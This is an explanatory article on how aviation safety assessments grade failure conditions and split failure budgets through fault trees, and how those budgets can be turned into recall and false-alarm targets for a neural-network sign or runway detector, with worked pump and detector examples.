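# Deriving Recall and False-Alarm Targets for a Learned Aircraft Component from Fault-Tree Failure Budgets

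## How aircraft failures are graded and how a detector's errors are counted

An aircraft manufacturer uses a system safety assessment to show a regulator that dangerous equipment failures will be rare enough. The manufacturer lists the ways each aircraft function can fail and grades each failure by the harm it could do. The grade determines how often that failure may occur per flight hour. Engineers then use a diagram called a fault tree to divide this limit among the parts that could cause the failure. They have done this for pumps, valves and circuit boards for several decades.

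An object detector is a newer kind of part, a neural network that learns from example images to mark where a runway, a sign or another aircraft appears in camera images. Its developers judge it by its recall, which is the share of images containing an object in which the detector finds it, and by how often it marks objects that are not there. No settled method connects those measures to a limit per flight hour. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that the available guidance leaves open how to derive a component's performance requirements from its share of the limit, and which measures those requirements should use. This is difficult partly because safety engineers and machine-learning engineers count different things.

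### Grading failures by their effect

A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft or its crew caused by one or more failures (other industries call it a hazard). Manufacturers identify failure conditions through a functional hazard assessment, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), usually cited as AC 25.1309-1B. The circular applies to transport aircraft, the category that includes airliners. It is not legally binding, but it describes one acceptable way to comply with the safety rule for aircraft systems, and a manufacturer may propose another.

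For each function, the assessors ask what would happen if the aircraft lost it and what would happen if it worked wrongly. They do this early in the design, using judgement and service experience, and consider the function separately from the equipment that will perform it. They take into account the phase of flight, the weather, other systems that do a similar job, and whether the crew would notice the problem in time to act. They then assign a severity class based on the worst credible effect. Complex equipment can have a simple list of failures. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, whose software may be complex but whose potential failures come down to false alerts, misleading information and the loss of the ability to predict windshear. Similarly, a detector may have millions of learned parameters, but its failures as seen from the cockpit are missed reports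 and wrong reports.

Each severity class sets a limit on the average probability of a failure condition, and this limit is the condition's failure budget. The table compares the limits for transport aircraft with those in the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), the corresponding circular for small aeroplanes. That circular divides aeroplanes into four classes. Class I typically covers aeroplanes with a single piston engine weighing up to 6,000 pounds (about 2,700 kg), Class II other aeroplanes up to that weight, Class III heavier ones, and Class IV commuter aircraft.

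| Severity class | Typical effect | Transport | Class I | Class II | Class III | Class IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
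| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |

All the limits are average probabilities per flight hour, so 10⁻⁵ means an average of one occurrence in 100,000 flight hours. The FAA asks that a result be "on the order of" the limit, and it suggests accepting results within a factor of two of the limit for major failure conditions and a factor of three for hazardous and catastrophic ones. It does not require a numerical analysis for minor failure conditions. The rule also does not allow any single failure to lead to a catastrophic failure condition, however improbable that failure is. Meeting the numerical limit is some evidence of compliance, but the FAA warns that it may not be enough.

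The severity class depends on how the aircraft uses the detector. Pai studies an emergency braking system that uses a camera and a neural network to detect No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. In the version Pai analyses, the system only warns the crew. The pilots are still supposed to see the signs themselves, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. Loss and malfunction of the alert are therefore both classed as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. If the same network had to stop the aircraft without a pilot's help, assessors might well choose a higher class, which would tighten the limit a hundredfold or more.

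Regulators are still settling the limits for newer kinds of aircraft. The Air Current, a trade publication, reports that the FAA has set four levels of safety objectives for powered-lift aircraft, which include winged electric air taxis, and that the levels depend only on passenger seating and weight. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that Europe's regulator plans to apply the airliner figure of 10⁻⁹ to electric aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas. A developer who reuses a detector in several aircraft could therefore face quite different budgets for the same failure.

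### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a short calculation that British regulators made for Concorde and then carried over into their general requirements. In the 1960s, as the FAA recounts, they put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶. They estimated roughly that a tenth of such accidents resulted from the aircraft's systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Checking that total directly would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results, a task they considered onerous and somewhat impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and they gave each an equal share:

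10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

An older European guidance text, *AMJ 25.1309*, states that the number 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the values since, reasoning that the safety achieved in service has been acceptable.

The FAA repeated the calculation for small aeroplanes. Single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility. About a tenth of these were due to the aeroplane's systems, which gives a rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The FAA assumed about ten catastrophic failure conditions, so the limit for each is 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. This limit is a thousand times higher than the one for airliners because the lightest aeroplanes have a worse accident record and fewer assumed catastrophic failure conditions.

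The 10⁻⁹ limit comes from a rounded accident rate, a rough one-tenth and a guess at the number of failure conditions, so a target derived from it should not be read too precisely. If an engineer starts from 10⁻⁹ and calculates a required recall of 98.37%, the last two digits are meaningless even if the arithmetic is correct.

### What "average probability per flight hour" means

The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour over a whole fleet. It is the number of times the failure condition should occur during the lives of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice engineers begin with a typical flight of average length. They calculate the probability of the failure condition on each flight over some relevant period, take the mean, and divide by the length of the flight:

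average probability per flight hour = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) ÷ (N × T),

where P₁ to P_N are the probabilities on N successive flights and T is the average flight time in hours. The probabilities can differ from flight to flight because some failures stay hidden. A backup that broke last week raises the risk on every flight until a mechanic finds it.

Because the probability of failure is divided by flight time, a system can meet the catastrophic limit on long flights but exceed it on short ones. An undated web essay, MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, shows this with two imaginary systems. One has a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour throughout the flight. The other has a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the first 30 minutes and zero afterwards. On a ten-hour flight, each has a 10⁻⁸ probability of failing, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which just meets the limit. On a two-hour flight, the first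 system still averages 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the second has the same 10⁻⁸ probability of failing spread over only two hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, five times the limit. The second system's risk grows with the number of take-offs, so it is higher per flight hour for aircraft on short routes, which take off more often.

The current circular rules out this averaging for failure conditions that can arise only in certain phases of flight. For these, the FAA wants the probability per flight divided by one hour, regardless of the flight's length. The second system's result is then 10⁻⁸ on both aircraft, so it fails the requirement on each. The rule usually applies to detectors, because a sign detector matters during taxiing and a runway detector during the approach. On a four-hour flight, ordinary averaging would allow such a detector four times as much risk per flight.

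Some engineers set failure limits per approach instead of per flight hour. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give a notional hazard table for vision-based landing in which "runway not detected" is a major failure condition with a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach. With one approach per flight, the FAA's conversion gives 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, which equals the limit for a major failure condition on the lightest aeroplanes and is ten times the limit for an airliner.

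### Development assurance levels

The severity class also determines how carefully the manufacturer must develop the equipment. Engineers can test a simple device exhaustively, but a complex one has too many possible states. For complex systems the FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The development assurance level sets how rigorous that work must be. In the usual scheme, which Durand and colleagues reproduce, catastrophic failure conditions call for level A, hazardous for B, major for C and minor for D. For software, part of the work is traceability, which means the developer has to link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check it and their results.

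A level and a failure probability are different things, although tables often print them side by side. In the small-aeroplane circular, the FAA asks for level C for a primary system on a Class I aeroplane whether the failure condition is major, hazardous or catastrophic, while the probability limit falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. The same level therefore goes with three different limits, so it can't imply a single failure rate. Hardware has traditionally received both a level and a numerical budget, and software only a level. Pai expects regulators to require both for a learned component, which is the trained model together with the processing before and after it.

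Two documents from SAE International, a standards body, give the details. *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), whose European counterpart is ED-135, describes the assessment methods, including fault trees. *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the wider development process, from requirements to verification, and refers readers to DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. SAE's recommended practices carry weight because regulators recognise them, but recognition can lag behind revisions. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) names the 2010 revision, ARP4754A, although the 2024 circular tells manufacturers to use the latest version.

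### Hits, misses and false positives

A camera delivers video as a series of images called frames. For each frame, the network produces a list of detections. A detection consists of a box around part of the image, a label such as "No Entry sign", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means a stronger detection. The score can be read as a probability only if the developers have checked that, for example, detections scored 0.9 are right nine times out of ten. The developers also choose a decision threshold, and the software discards every detection that scores below it.

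To measure the errors, people first mark the true position of each object in a set of test images. A detection counts as a hit if its label is right and its box overlaps the true box sufficiently. (A common criterion is that the area the two boxes share must be at least half of the area they cover together.) An object without a matching detection is a miss, or false negative. A detection without a matching object is a false positive. Two ratios then describe the result:

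recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

precision = hits ÷ (hits + false positives)

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that correspond to real objects. If each image contains at most one object, recall is the same whether we count objects or images.

In an invented test, a detector processes 2,000 images from taxiing aircraft, of which 1,000 show one sign each and 1,000 show none. At a decision threshold of 0.5, it has 950 hits, 50 misses and 20 false positives, all in the images without signs. Its recall is 95% and its precision is about 98%. At a threshold of 0.8, it keeps only its stronger detections and has 900 hits, 100 misses and 4 false positives. Precision rises to 99.6% and recall falls to 90%. The same network produces both results, so a recall figure means little without the threshold and the number of false positives.

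Another weakness of precision as a safety measure is that it depends on how common the object is. Half of the images in the test contain a sign. If only one image in 100 does so in service, then 100,000 images at the lower threshold yield 950 hits and 1,980 false positives, and precision drops from 98% to 32%. It drops because there are far more empty images that can produce false positives, even though the detector is no worse. Recall does not change with the proportion of empty images, but it does change if the signs in service are harder to see than those in the test.

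### From single images to reports

An aircraft system would rarely act on one image. The software after the network usually applies a confirmation rule, which reports an object only after enough detections in a run of images. In the braking system that Pai describes, the software checks 12 successive results and reports a sign if at least a set number of them are detections, in any order. This confirmation threshold applies to the number of images with a detection and is separate from the decision threshold, which applies to the score of a detection within one image.

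A tracker estimates an object's position and motion, predicts where the object should appear in the next image, and matches new detections to that prediction. It can therefore keep following an object that goes undetected for a few images, and it can reject detections that jump about in ways no real object would. Earlier work on the braking system called its confirmation rule "tracking", but Pai corrects the term because the rule does not follow objects from one image to the next.

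The length of the run depends on how much time the aircraft has. Pai's example assumes a taxiing speed of up to 15.43 metres per second, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, braking at 6 metres per second squared, and a sign that the system must detect from 85 metres at most. The aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while it brakes. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the detector. Twelve images in that time is about ten per second.

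At that rate an hour of taxiing produces 36,000 images. The invented detector, at its lower threshold, marks a sign in 2% of empty images, or roughly 700 false positives per hour of taxiing. The limit for a malfunction of the alert is one per 1,000 flight hours. These figures are not directly comparable, because a false positive in one image becomes a false alarm only if the confirmation rule accepts it. Scattered false positives would almost never pass the rule, whereas a billboard that resembles a No Entry sign could produce twelve in a row.

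Recall is just as hard to compare with the budget. A recall of 95% doesn't show how many signs an aircraft meets in an hour or how the misses are distributed. Suppose the 1,000 test images with a sign came from about 83 approaches to a sign, with twelve images each, and the detector missed 50 images, giving a recall of 95%. If the 50 misses fall on 50 different approaches, the detector still finds every sign in at least eleven images, and the crew receives every alert. If 48 of the misses are all the images from four approaches, the aircraft passes four signs with no alert.

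## How a fault tree divides a failure budget

A failure budget covers a whole failure condition, to which several parts of the aircraft usually contribute. Before engineers can set a target for one part, they must decide how much of the budget it may use. They do this during the preliminary system safety assessment, when they examine a proposed design and its safety requirements. Once the design is complete, they use a final system safety assessment to check whether it meets those requirements.

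Both assessments commonly use a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a top event (here the failure condition) into the combinations of lower events that can cause it. Engineers work down the tree to divide the budget into a limit for each part, and work up it from each part's failure probability to check that the total stays within the budget. Pai describes the upward calculation as a form of validation and adds that engineers may also work downwards, using the logic of the tree and "various heuristics". They may repeat these steps several times. *Battery-Electric Powertrain System Design for the HorizonUAM Multirotor Air Taxi Concept* (2023) describes such a process for an electric air taxi, whose fault trees and hazard assessments developed alongside changes to its propulsion system.

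### Building the tree

Suppose two pumps circulate coolant through one shared pipe to an aircraft's flight computers, and either pump is enough on its own. The top event, loss of cooling, has two immediate causes: the pipe fails, or neither pump delivers coolant. The second happens only if pump A and pump B have both failed.

The tree could continue into the bearings and seals of each pump. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a guide written for NASA, advises engineers to stop at the highest level for which they have data, because finer detail often makes the result less certain. Here that level is the whole pump. The tree therefore has three basic events, events that receive a probability and are not broken down further: the pipe fails, pump A fails and pump B fails.

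A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is just enough to cause the top event. The cooling system has two. One contains only the pipe failure, and the other contains both pump failures.

### OR, AND and voting gates

The symbols that join events in a fault tree are gates. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough to cause the event above. For two events A and B, the probability is

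P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

When the probabilities are small, engineers usually drop the last term and just add. For two independent events with a probability of 0.001 each, the sum is 0.002 and the exact answer is 0.001999. The sum can be too high but never too low, even if the events are dependent. Adding also takes much less work. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* points out that the exact formula for 30 cut sets has more than a billion terms.

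Under an AND gate, all the lower events must occur:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given that A has occurred).

If A and B are independent, the second factor is P(B), so the probability that both occur is P(A) times P(B). For two events with a probability of 0.001 each, that is one in a million. If B occurs whenever A does, it is one in a thousand.

An unjustified assumption of independence generally makes the top event look too likely under an OR gate and too unlikely under an AND gate, as the National Research Council's *Probability and Reliability Analysis* (1998) explains. Engineers can therefore safely split a budget over an OR gate without knowing whether the branches are related, but if they do the same under an AND gate, they can miss most of the risk.

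A K-of-N gate, or voting gate, covers the cases in between, where K failures among N channels are enough to cause the event above. Suppose a computer reads three altitude sensors and uses the value on which at least two agree. One wrong sensor loses the vote, so a wrong altitude requires two wrong sensors. There are three possible pairs. If each sensor is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least two wrong sensors is

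3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p².

With p = 0.001, this is about three in a million. For other numbers of channels, the approximation is the number of ways to choose K channels from N, multiplied by p to the power K. Like the AND gate calculation, it assumes that the channels fail independently.

### Exposure time and hidden failures

Gates combine probabilities, but for hardware engineers usually start from a failure rate, which is the average number of failures per hour. If the rate λ is constant, the probability of a failure within t hours is

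P = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt.

The approximation works well when λt is below about 0.1. A pump that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, so its probability of failing during a four-hour flight is about 4 × 10⁻⁴.

The time t in this formula is the exposure time, the period between one moment when the part is known to work and the next. PTC's *SAE Fault Tree Calculations*, a software company's guide to aircraft practice, explains how to set it. If the part works at the start of the flight and runs throughout, the exposure time is the length of the flight. It is shorter for a part used only in certain phases, if someone checks it at the start of the flight or just before use. If mechanics test a part only every 20 flights, its exposure time can be as long as 20 flights.

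Long exposure times matter because of latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. The probability that a part has failed unnoticed rises from zero just after a check to λT just before the next one, where T is the interval between checks, and averages about λT/2. For two latent parts that mechanics check at the same time, MathPages shows an average probability of (λT)²/3 that both have failed. Multiplying the two averages gives (λT)²/4, which is too low because both parts are most likely to be in a failed state at the same time, late in the interval.

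The calculation also depends on whether anyone would notice the top event. A crew will soon notice a loss of cooling, so that condition lasts for one flight at most, but an aircraft could fly for weeks with a failed warning system. For failures that can go unnoticed, the FAA adds the probability that the failure existed before the flight to the probability that it occurs during the flight. Suppose a warning unit has a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a check every 1,000 hours and flights of four hours. On an average flight, the probability that the unit has failed is about 5 × 10⁻⁴. Dividing by four gives about 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, which is 125 times the failure rate. MathPages' *The Arsenal Companion* reports that people in industry and at the regulators have disputed this treatment, and that the FAA has often treated the probability per flight hour as equal to the failure rate. The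 formulas in the FAA's 2024 circular do count failures from before the flight.

### A hardware budget worked through

Suppose that assessors classify the loss of cooling as hazardous, which sets a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and that the average flight lasts four hours. Engineers might begin by splitting the limit as follows:

- Shared pipe: 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour
- Both pumps: 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour
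- Reserve for causes that they have not yet found: 2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

The pipe and the pumps sit under an OR gate, so their shares and the reserve simply add up to 10⁻⁷. The pipe's share is also its highest permitted failure rate, because its failure is enough on its own. (The FAA's ban on single failures applies to catastrophic failure conditions, and this one is hazardous.)

The pumps need another step because an AND gate multiplies probabilities, and multiplying two rates per hour would not give a rate per hour. The engineers first convert the pumps' share to a probability per flight:

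4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour × 4 hours = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per flight.

If the pumps are identical and independent, and the crew confirms before each flight that both work, the probability p that each fails during the flight must satisfy

p² = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, so p = 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.

Dividing by four hours gives a maximum allowed failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for each pump. This is 2,500 times the rate allowed for the pipe, because one working pump is enough.

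For the upward check, suppose the supplier's pumps fail at 10⁻⁴ per hour and the pipe at 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Both pumps fail on 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ of flights, or 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. Adding the pipe's rate gives 8 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which is within the limit and leaves the reserve untouched.

The result depends on flight length. On eight-hour flights, both pumps would fail on 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ of flights, or 8 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. Their branch would use twice its share because each pump has more time to fail after the other. If the aircraft needed cooling only during the approach, the engineers would follow the FAA's rule for such functions and divide the probability per flight by one hour.

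### When one pump can fail unnoticed

Now suppose pump B has no fault indicator and mechanics check it only every 100 flight hours, or 25 flights. Pump A's failures are still obvious, and mechanics repair them before the next flight. According to PTC's *Explicit Modeling*, the aviation guidelines use separate basic events for a part failing before the flight and failing during it.

Pump B has run for no unchecked hours before the first flight in the interval and for 96 before the last. The average is 48 hours, so the probability that the pump has already failed before take-off averages 10⁻⁴ × 48, or 4.8 × 10⁻³. The current flight adds 4 × 10⁻⁴, which brings the total to 5.2 × 10⁻³. Pump A can still fail only during the current flight, with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴. The branch then comes to

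4 × 10⁻⁴ × 5.2 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per flight, or 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

This is 13 times the pumps' share, although neither pump fails more often than before. Including the pipe raises the probability of losing cooling to 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which is more than five times the limit and well beyond the factor of three that the FAA might accept.

The engineers have several ways to repair the budget:

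- They could add a monitor that shows the crew when pump B has failed, which would restore the original result.
- They could give the pumps the whole reserve. Their share would rise to 6 × 10⁻⁸, which would allow a check every second flight.
- They could keep the 100-hour interval and buy better pumps. Each pump's failure rate would have to fall to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one failure in about 36,000 hours.

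The FAA prefers the monitor. It asks manufacturers to eliminate, as far as practical, latent failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition. Where they can't, one acceptable approach is to keep the product of failure rate and exposure time at or below 1/1000. That product is 1/100 for the original pump B over 100 hours. It is 2.8/1000 for the better pump, so that pump also misses the criterion, although the fault tree's total is now within the budget. The manufacturer would have to show that meeting the criterion was impractical.

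In one of the FAA's own examples, a design also fails despite an acceptable total. The design has a catastrophic failure condition with seven minimal cut sets, and flights last 2.5 hours. The cut sets add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, just inside the limit of 10⁻⁹. One cut set pairs an active failure with a latent one that can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours. The latent failure's probability reaches 4/1000, which breaks the 1/1000 rule. The FAA also limits the risk that remains once a latent failure has happened. For catastrophic failure conditions caused by two failures, the active failures that could complete the combination must have a combined probability of no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Two more cut sets break this rule because they share a latent failure and their active failures are too frequent.

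### Choosing the split

The engineers could have given the pipe and the pumps unequal shares of the failure budget. The fault tree determines how the parts' failures combine and the severity class determines the total budget, but many splits satisfy both. Here are three for the original system, in which the crew checks both pumps before each four-hour flight.

| Pipe, per hour | Both pumps, per hour | Reserve, per hour | Highest failure rate of each pump, per hour |
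|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The second split more than doubles the pumps' share but lets each pump fail only 1.5 times as often, because each pump's failure limit depends on the square root of that share. It also requires the pipe to be four times as reliable. If pumps are easy to improve and pipes are not, the third split is the better choice.

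Engineers therefore start from what suppliers can achieve. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe assigning a goal to the top event, passing it down the tree and trying several allocations to see which are feasible. For a new design, they use data from earlier systems, adjusted for important changes, or published figures for similar parts. They report that fewer than a fifth of the contributors usually account for most of the top event's probability. An equal split would give most parts more budget than they need and leave too little for those few.

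If no supplier can meet a limit, engineers can change the architecture. A single pump in the cooling system would have needed a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Adding a second pump relaxed that to 10⁻⁴, but it also added weight and maintenance and required engineers to show that the pumps fail independently.

The size of the reserve is also a judgement. The FAA says that data on component failure rates are seldom precise enough for accurate estimates, and it asks manufacturers to allow for this uncertainty cautiously. A part's limit therefore depends on the data, architecture and margin that the engineers chose. If a learned component cannot meet its limit, the engineers may be able to give it some of the budget from elsewhere before rejecting it.

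### The two assumptions behind the sums

The arithmetic is valid for hardware only if engineers know the failure rates and if the failures under AND and voting gates are independent.

Service records provide most of the support for the first assumption. The FAA asks for constant rates that apply after early manufacturing defects have shown up and before parts begin to wear out. The rates should cover all causes of failure and, where possible, come from the same or similar parts in similar surroundings. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the sources, from records of the actual component in use down to standard reliability handbooks. If engineers can't confirm a figure on which the result depends, the FAA wants them to build in extra caution or show that the conclusion would hold with a different figure.

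Good data on each part do not guarantee a credible total probability. Stamatelatos and colleagues call calculated probabilities of 10⁻⁹ or lower "fictitious" because they generally mean that the analysts have overlooked a more likely way for the top event to happen. The FAA's limit for catastrophic failure conditions is exactly 10⁻⁹, which is another reason not to rely on the calculated figure alone.

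The second assumption is harder to support with records, because two parts may each have a long service history without anyone having seen them fail together. Engineers often describe the dependence with a beta factor, the fraction of a part's failures whose cause also disables its partners. Suppose the beta factor of the pumps is 1%. A shared cause then stops both pumps at a rate of

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

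The shared-cause failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour is 25 times the pumps' share and ten times the limit for the top event. To stay within the share, no more than one pump failure in 2,500 could have a shared cause, even if the pumps never failed together by coincidence. If the shared cause would also stop a third pump, adding one would reduce the independent part of the branch from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour, but the shared-cause rate would still be 10⁻⁶. A correct fault tree includes the shared cause as a separate basic event, joined by an OR gate to the independent failures.

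### How engineers look for common causes

A common cause is a single condition that defeats several channels assumed to fail independently. The FAA divides the search for common causes into three analyses, each covering a different kind of link between the parts.

In a zonal safety analysis, engineers go through each zone of the aircraft and check whether a fault in one item could harm its neighbours, and whether installation or maintenance work there could damage several systems. If both pumps sit in the same bay, for example, a leak from one could soak the other's electrical connector. The fault tree would not show this because it records what the parts do, not where they are.

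Particular risk analysis starts from events outside the systems under study, such as a fire, a burst tyre, a bird strike, lightning or fragments from a broken engine. For each event, engineers trace everything it could damage, at once or in sequence. If fragments from one engine could cut the power cables of both pumps, for example, they might route the cables along opposite sides of the fuselage.

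Common mode analysis checks whether the events under each AND gate are independent. It covers mistakes in specification, design, manufacture, installation and maintenance, as well as environmental conditions that the particular risk analysis has missed. Identical parts need special attention because they can share a design flaw or a bad batch of material. Two detectors trained on the same images could likewise fail on the same kinds of input. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of valves that workers installed backwards, which went unnoticed because nobody tested them afterwards. They suggest using different kinds of equipment for redundant channels where shared weaknesses are a concern.

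People can also make failures dependent. The National Research Council describes a twin-engine aircraft whose crew responds to one failed engine by shutting down the healthy one. The aircraft loses both engines although only one malfunctioned. Multiplying the two eng ​​ine failure probabilities does not account for this case. The council warned in 1998 that neither the FAA nor industry was handling dependence carefully enough.

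The FAA's current circular counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent of each other. If the cooling system's engineers could not show this for their two pumps, they would have to treat the pair as one part. With no evidence about how often the pumps fail together, the cautious figure for the branch would be the failure rate of one pump, 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is a thousand times the limit for the loss of cooling. If that loss were catastrophic, the rule against single failures would exclude the design.

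## Whether a learned component's errors belong in a fault tree

The basic events in the cooling system's fault tree were a broken pipe and two failed pumps. A programming error in the pumps' controller could also stop the coolant, but by convention engineers would not give that error a probability in the tree. A neural network is also software, so before engineers can assign it part of a failure budget, they need a reason to treat its errors differently from other software errors or to doubt the convention.

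### Why software has no number in the tree

The usual argument has four steps:

1. A failure rate describes parts that work for a while and then break. Nobody can predict when a particular pump will wear out, so engineers count how often pumps of that type fail.
2. Software does not wear out. An error is in the program from the start, and the same input always produces the same wrong result. Engineers call such errors systematic.
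3. A systematic error therefore has no failure rate. It is either in the program or not, and developers who find it can remove it for good.
4. Manufacturers should control software errors through careful development, with a rigour that depends on the development assurance level, and leave them out of the fault tree's arithmetic.

According to Pai, the omission is deliberate. The software and hardware standards, DO-178C and DO-254, avoid failure probabilities and focus on finding and correcting development errors. This practice assumes that errors will be unlikely enough if developers follow recognised methods, according to *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino (Dalla Corte, 2026). The numerical part of the assessment then mainly covers the computer's hardware and the reliability of its inputs.

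The same argument seems to apply to a trained network. Developers usually stop training the network before it enters service, and from then on the same image always produces the same detections.

### Pai's failure probability for a network

Pai agrees that a fixed network's errors are systematic but rejects the third step. The network always gives the same answer to a given image, but the images it receives vary. If some images arrive more often than others, wrong answers also have a long-run frequency.

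Suppose that 3% of the sign images at an airport have the sun directly behind the sign, and another 1% show a sign half covered by snow. A network misses the sign in all of these images and finds it in all the others. Nothing about the network is random, but over a long period it will miss the sign in 4% of the images. Pai's definition of failure probability generalises this calculation:

P(wrong answer) = Σ 1(x) × P(x)

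Here x is a possible input and P(x) is the long-run share of inputs that are x. The term 1(x) equals 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The sum runs over all possible inputs. In the example, the sum is 1 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.01 + 0 × 0.96 = 0.04.

Pai proves that the failure probability of a network that makes yes-or-no decisions equals its generalization error under the zero-one loss, a quantity machine-learning engineers already use. Generalization error is the network's average loss, or penalty per answer, on new inputs from the conditions in which it will work. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the share of wrong answers. Formally, the average runs over pairs of inputs and correct answers, but the penalty depends only on the input, so summing over the correct answers gives the formula above.

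The sign detector fits this description because Pai counts its response to each image of a sign as either a hit or a miss. The failure probability for these images is one minus the recall, and Pai later uses this relation to convert a failure budget into a recall target.

Pai then puts the learned component into the braking system's fault tree. The top event, a malfunction of the alert, can result from a fault in the cockpit warning system, a malfunction of the braking controller or a random hardware failure. The controller can malfunction because the learned component misses a sign or reports one that is not there, so Pai includes the component's malfunction as a basic event with its own probability. Logic errors in the ordinary software of the controller and the warning system could also cause the top event, but Pai follows convention and leaves them out.

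SAE's recommended practice allows only hardware failures as basic events, and Pai defends departing from it in two ways. The first is that the arithmetic of a fault tree works with any probability, whether or not it comes from a hardware failure rate. This is correct, because the gate formulas do not depend on why an event happens. The second is that the tree is used here to set requirements, not to show that the component meets them. This defence is narrower, because engineers still have to work back up the tree at the end of the design, using a failure probability measured on realistic image sequences.

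### An unknown mix of inputs

Pai's formula requires the relative frequency of every possible input, which nobody knows for camera images. Developers can instead estimate the formula's whole sum by testing the network on a random sample of the images it will meet in service and measuring the share it gets wrong. Pai therefore relies on representative test data and a careful description of the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. The description has to give the limits of those conditions and how often each one occurs.

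A test set that contains the right conditions in the wrong proportions can give a misleading average. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the FAA by engineers at GE Aerospace and GE Vernova. Their example is a small network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to the runway centre line. Its creators trained it on about 179,000 simulated images, split almost equally between morning, afternoon, overcast and night. On test images, its mean squared error was 3.2 in the morning, 3.7 in the afternoon, 2.7 under overcast skies and 15.7 at night.

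With equal shares of the four conditions, the average is 6.4. If half of an operator's landings took place at night and the rest were spread evenly over the other conditions, the average for the same network would be 9.5, about 50% higher. These figures are squared errors, not shares of wrong answers, but shares of wrong answers average in the same way. A network's failure probability is therefore meaningful only for a stated mix of conditions.

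Hardware failure rates also depend on operating conditions, but a pump supplier can often draw on years of service records. Before any aircraft has flown with a new detector, its developers have to predict the mix of images it will receive.

Developers must also decide which inputs belong in the sum. Pai argues that blurred, distorted and otherwise abnormal images should count, because failures on them usually reflect a poor description of the network's operating conditions. Pai suggests splitting the generalization error into one part for these disturbances and another for ordinary unfamiliar images, but leaves the method for future work. The sum excludes images from outside the operational design domain, which Pai expects the rest of the system to keep away from the network. If a monitor does this, the fault tree needs another event for when the monitor lets such an image through.

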